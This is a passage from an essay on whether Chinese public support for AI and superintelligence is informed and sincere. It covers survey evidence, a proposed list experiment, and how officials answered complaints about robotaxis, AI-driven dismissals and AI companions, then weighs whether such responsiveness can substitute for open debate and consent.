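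International comparisons give this explanation some support. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, based on a 2025 survey of 30 countries, found that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". Among the rich countries in Gillespie and colleagues' study, South Korea and Singapore had the largest shares who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, at 49% and 47%. Both became rich within living memory, and South Korea kept its tradition of protest as it did so and has had a competitive press since the late 1980s. But China's share, at 69%, is 20 points higher than South Korea's, so growth may not fully explain it. Nigeria also fits the explanation poorly, because it has more support than China without a comparable record of growth. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries may expect more from AI because it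 can fill gaps in services such as healthcare.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that most survey questions are too crude to separate enthusiasm for AI from anxiety about missing out. The essay recalls that more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in state industry by the end of 1999, many of them in the north-east, while the south-east boomed. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the resulting outlook as a "last bus" mentality, in which anyone who misses the current opportunity may never get another. A person who thinks this way will rush to learn AI and may tell a pollster that it is beneficial, without feeling they had a choice.

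According to Asterisk, much of the record of the layoffs was censored or omitted, while television dramas celebrate the people who did well. If people expect technology to make them richer partly because they have heard mostly from those who prospered, their optimism comes from both economic growth and control of information.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A survey experiment could show which kind of support is most common. Researchers would ask some respondents directly whether China should build AI far more capable than any human, and use a list experiment to ask the rest. Beforehand, a random half of each group would read the arguments that Chinese articles tend to leave out and the best replies to them. The other half would read about something unrelated.

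| Main kind of support | List experiment instead of a direct question | Missing arguments first |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and informed | Little change | Little change |
| Sincere but uninformed | Little change | Support changes |
| Insincere | Support falls | Direct answers may stay the same, whatever people think |

Support might rise after people read the missing arguments, because some would conclude that China had to win the AI race. That would still show that their earlier opinion depended on not having read them. The arguments about the Chinese state should be kept separate from the technical ones, because readers in China have had more chance to read the technical ones.

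The researchers would need a large sample, because with only 1,000 readers of each version of the list in each half, they could miss a change of less than about 10 points in the list results. They would also have to survey the same people again months later, as Chen and Yang did, to see whether any change lasted.

China Leadership Monitor notes that scholars have surveyed political attitudes in China since the 1980s and still do, although research has become more restricted under Xi. The technical half of the experiment might be possible, because Chinese newspapers already print such arguments. Asking people to read about how the Party might abuse superintelligence is the part most likely to reveal something new, but it could put respondents and researchers at risk.

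Comparing regions is a safer way to test the growth explanation. If good experiences of economic change make people welcome AI, support should be higher in the south-east than in the north-east, where the layoffs were worst, even among people with the same income and education. Censorship is mostly national, so it should not produce such a difference. Existing surveys are too small for this comparison. The north-east has about 7% of China's population, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only about 70 people from there.

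## Whether official response to complaints can replace open debate

Besides surveys, Chinese officials learn what people want from petitions, complaints and angry posts, and they have changed AI policy several times after an outcry. A defender of the system could therefore argue that people in China already have a say about AI. If so, the lack of open debate matters less than the argument about China assumes.

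### Why rulers want to hear complaints

Leaders without competitive elections or a free press struggle to find out which groups have become dangerously unhappy and which local officials are doing a bad job. Lorentzen (2013), in *Regularizing Rioting*, argues that tolerating small protests about narrow economic grievances helps with both problems. Workers who gather to demand unpaid wages, for example, show the leadership where something has gone wrong without threatening its rule.

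The following year, Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, used a mathematical model to apply similar reasoning to the press. Investigative journalists help the central government by exposing bad local officials. But if they could report everything, unhappy readers might discover how numerous they were and rebel together. Under some conditions, the government therefore does best by permitting reports on lower officials and adjusting how many it allows according to social tension. Suppose censors step in after journalists have exposed 20 badly run towns. The government now knows of 20 officials to punish, but readers can't tell how many other towns are angry.

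He and Warren (2017), in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, describe a more ambitious kind of listening. They define democracy by people's powers over decisions that affect them, such as votes and rights, and deliberation as influence through giving reasons, without threats or payments. The two usually go together, but a ruler can invite people to argue about a policy and still keep the power to decide, which He and Warren call authoritarian deliberation. Officials gain information from it, contain discontent that might have become protest, and share the blame for painful choices.

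Some of these exercises give citizens real influence. In 2005 the city of Wenling held a deliberative poll on its budget, in which a nearly random sample of residents discussed the options before giving their opinions. It was so popular that the city made it permanent. In Haining, panels that include ordinary citizens, lawyers and mediators vote on whether petitioners have a legitimate grievance, and a 2014 rule requires the results to be released immediately. He and Warren found that such forums were still developing even as Xi tightened political control.

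There is also experimental evidence that officials respond to citizens. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent online requests to 2,103 county governments and varied what the writer said. According to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, about 23% of counties answered an ordinary request, compared with 31% when the writer threatened collective action, 30% when they threatened to tell higher officials, and 26% when they professed loyalty. Threats raised the response rate, but most requests still went unanswered.

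### From the Wuhan taxis to national guidelines

In AI policy, the best example for the view that official response can replace open debate begins in June 2024, when a Wuhan taxi company accused technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, notes that most of the company's letter was about ride-hailing apps, and that the pedestrian whom a robotaxi hit soon afterwards had been jaywalking and was not seriously hurt. Yet several policy advisers independently credited this outcry with changing official thinking.

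That is a surprisingly large effect for a short online row. Someone also told Sheehan that taxi drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan could find no trace of this "strike" online. It may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence. If it happened, it would help explain the official reaction, since Chen and colleagues found that the threat of collective action makes officials more responsive.

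In Sheehan's small surveys of policy advisers, job losses have become a greater concern, and in 2026 catastrophic risk ranked far behind jobs and misinformation. This is also what one would expect if officials pay most attention to what people complain about, because nobody has yet suffered from the loss of control of a superintelligence.

The next changes came through labour law. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of a technology company that had dismissed an employee after giving the work to AI. The company argued that AI had materially changed the circumstances in which it had signed the contract, which can be a lawful ground for dismissal. Stephen G. explains in *China on AI Job Loss* that the arbitrator disagreed, because such a change has to be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster or a new government policy, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company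 had to pay 791,815 yuan, or about 114,000 dollars.

A court in Hangzhou took a similar view in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk, the authorities in both cases rejected the argument that an employer may dismiss someone simply because AI can do the job more cheaply. On paper, this gives Chinese workers more protection than most Americans have. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, notes that American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

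The protection may be weaker in practice. Companies can let short-term contracts run out or hire workers through agencies. Zhihu users added that an employer who loses a case may only have to pay the severance it already owed, and that many employees avoid arbitration because a record of it could put off future employers. But a friend told Sheehan that workers often bring such cases and win. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow layoffs and gain time, not as a permanent solution.

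Policy on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, changed in a similar way. State media had welcomed them as a growing industry and a possible way to help care for the elderly. Then bots on the Dream Island platform produced sexualised content harmful to minors, and the Shanghai authorities publicly ordered the platform to fix the problem. Courts also began to hear cases about AI pornography and the use of people's likenesses. The rules on human-like AI that followed in 2026 limit how minors may use such services.

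Official institutions also began to press for more protection at work. In a June 2026 editorial, *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of the state-run trade union federation, asked how to build a strong "dam" for workers' rights. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newspaper called for closer oversight of algorithms and argued that the government should not leave automation to market forces when its only aim is to cut jobs.

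The government's main response was a document on AI and employment, which the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 23 October. In January, the labour ministry had promised to issue it (Li, *New policies seek to boost employment*, 2026). The document sets out 18 tasks in six areas, from creating new AI occupations to strengthening social security (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026).

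The guidelines are most cautious about the speed of change. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), officials should prioritise AI in dangerous work and sectors short of labour, and carefully manage its scope, pace and intensity in labour-intensive industries. The government encourages, but does not require, companies to warn affected employees in advance and help them into new roles. According to the Chinese text, officials should also assess the risk to jobs when reviewing certain projects that could cause heavy losses, and include AI in their plans for preventing mass unemployment.

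The national policy came a little over two years after the taxi company's letter. Nobody has shown that the letter caused the policy, and the leadership had other reasons to worry about jobs. Youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2025, a record under the counting method China had adopted two years earlier. Still, this series of rulings and documents is strong evidence that the government cares what people think.

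### Comments on draft rules

The government sometimes asks for public comment before it issues rules. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of its Interim Measures for generative AI and gave the public about a month to comment. The draft required everything a chatbot wrote to be true and accurate. The final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted services not open to the public. The rules on human-like AI also began as a draft for comment, in December 2025.

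These consultations have some value because anyone can read the whole draft and object before it takes effect. But it is hard to tell how much the comments matter. The 2023 changes mostly eased the rules for companies, and Sheehan links them to Chinese leaders' greater concern with catching up after the release of ChatGPT. The regulator also does not normally publish the comments it receives, so outsiders can't compare what the public asked for with the final rules.

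The national internet ID proposal that Lao Dongyan criticised in 2024 was also open for public comment, yet Weibo banned the accounts of Lao and another professor after they gave their opinions in public. They could presumably have sent the same objections to the ministry without trouble, but Lao's followers would not have known about them.

### What citizens learn from one another's complaints

Complaints can keep a government well informed without informing the public. In Lorentzen's model of the press, the government can safely allow some criticism only because unhappy people remain unsure how many others are unhappy. The more accurately the model describes China, the less people there can learn about each other's views from the criticism the government allows.

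The Wuhan dispute was a partial exception. For a few weeks in 2024, anyone who followed the trending topics could see that many people worried about robotaxis and many others did not. Public anger has sometimes spread through the press too. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described the plight of delivery drivers, who broke traffic rules to meet deadlines set by the platforms' algorithms. According to Stephen G., state media then criticised the platforms, and the following summer regulators told them to loosen the deadlines and pay at least the minimum wage. In both cases the targets were companies, and readers would have had more trouble following a similar debate about the police's use of AI.

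The state also chooses which disputes become well known. Daum told ChinaTalk that police, prosecutors and courts are supposed to look for the educational value in their cases and inform the public of it. The Beijing and Hangzhou decisions were both officially labelled "representative cases", and state media publicised the Beijing decision widely. The authorities can also keep a case quiet when they do not want to draw attention to an issue.

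The record of official responsiveness looks better than it is, because the complaints about robotaxis, dismissals and AI companions are ones that officials decided to answer, and nobody has a list of those they ignored or suppressed. A Chinese reader who sees only the successes may reasonably conclude that the government will respond to any serious problem with AI, including one it caused itself.

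### Nobody to press the case

People whose complaints go unanswered have few ways to act together. China's only legal union federation is state-run and has about 300 million members on paper. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell University, told ChinaTalk that many of its officials do their best at "a job that is completely impossible". The state tells them to represent workers but doesn't let them confront management or lead a strike.

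Two sets of proposals from 2025 suggest that the federation can insist on very little. At that year's session of the national legislature, the federation's Lü Guoquan pointed to measures from Spain, South Korea and Japan that China could adopt, including a ban on replacing more than 30% of the workers in one position and an extra tax to pay for unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs and a system to warn of job losses.

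The October 2026 guidelines include a warning system and encourage companies to try a buffer period before layoffs. They contain neither the 30% limit nor the tax, and they don't mention trade unions. One comparison can't show whose advice influenced the guidelines, and a government keen on AI had its own reasons to prefer Liu's cheaper ideas. But an independent union could have campaigned for the limit or called a strike over it, while the official federation could only suggest it.

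Having someone else speak for a community can also be a poor substitute for asking its members. ChinaTalk gives the example of land for data centres. Villages own their land collectively, so residents could in theory lease it and share the rent, but village heads often make the deal on behalf of people who never meaningfully agreed to it.

The lack of independent groups matters even more for superintelligence than for jobs. Taxi drivers who earn less and employees who lose their jobs know they have been harmed, and can complain without anyone's help. Superintelligence hasn't yet harmed anyone, so somebody has to study the danger, explain it and bring together the people who are worried. In the United States, nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute do this. Chinese scientists can warn the government, as Zeng Yi has done in the Party's newspaper, but they can't found an organisation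 that recruits the public and campaigns against the government's AI plans.

### Complaints after the fact

Complaints work best against harm that someone can still repair. The regulators could loosen the delivery deadlines, and the company in Beijing could compensate the employee it had dismissed. Delivery drivers had to wait most of a year for the new rules, but the rules could still help them. If people lost control of a superintelligence, a government might never be able to respond to their complaints, so their agreement would have to come first.

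A defender can reply that Chinese officials sometimes plan ahead. The October guidelines include early warnings and risk assessments, and Yicai Global quotes the prominent economist Cai Fang, who wants institutions and policies ready before AI affects jobs. Public comment periods also come before a rule takes effect. The reply is fair for jobs, because officials can watch the first losses and prepare for more.

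But these measures concern how to carry out a decision the leadership has already made. In the same guidelines that urge caution in labour-intensive industries, the State Council tells officials to press on with the "AI+" plan and to guide public opinion towards a good atmosphere for employment. Nobody has asked the public to comment on whether China should build superintelligence. An official who slows the rollout of robotaxis in one city also does not give people the chance to reject them altogether.

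A complaint is not a form of consent either. A driver who accepts compensation for lost fares has settled a claim about fares but has not agreed to whatever AI company executives build next, and neither have the people who never complained.

A government can't meet the Statement's demand for public buy-in just by looking after the public well. The defender might say that results matter more than procedure, and that if Chinese officials protect workers from AI better than American politicians do, perhaps Chinese workers are better off without an open debate. On jobs, that could turn out to be true. But a patient whose doctor chooses the right treatment without asking has not consented to it, even if the patient recovers and is grateful.

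### Which conditions the process can meet

Official responsiveness does improve access to material information. Because of the outcry over jobs, Chinese readers can now find court rulings, official forecasts of disruption and draft regulations, many of them more detailed than anything they could have read in 2023. They learn much less about the state's own use of AI, and complaints about jobs have not produced the missing arguments about who would control a superintelligence.

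Official response to complaints can also improve public understanding, within the same limits. An employee who reads about the Beijing case learns what an employer may and may not do with AI, and someone who reads a draft rule on AI companions learns what these products can do to children. People who have thought about these smaller problems may find it easier to grasp how a superintelligence might escape control, though neither example explains that.

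A complaint process can't give people the freedom to refuse. A complaint is a request that officials can reject, however often they agree to others. People sometimes win individual disputes, as the dismissed employee in Beijing did, but they have no way to withhold permission for a national project, and those who object too publicly may lose their online accounts.

Official response to complaints also cannot reliably show people what others think, as long as most comments stay unpublished and censors break up discussions that might lead to protest. A trending topic may reveal shared doubts for a week or two, but the people who have those doubts do not decide whether it stays up longer.

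The forums that He and Warren describe come closest to meeting all four conditions. A deliberative poll on superintelligence could gather a random sample of Chinese citizens, let them hear the arguments on every side and publish the result. Such forums have taken on harder subjects before. Baogang He suggested that citizens' juries might consider petitions, and in 2005 officials dismissed the idea as "too idealistic", but local governments later used juries for that purpose, and public forums debated land seizures and demolitions.

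But these were mostly local matters, and the leadership chooses what people may discuss. A poll on superintelligence could count as consent only if the participants heard the case against giving the Party control of such a system and the government promised in advance to accept a refusal. The government would then have given up control over the agenda and the decision. According to He and Warren, this control is what makes this kind of deliberation authoritarian.
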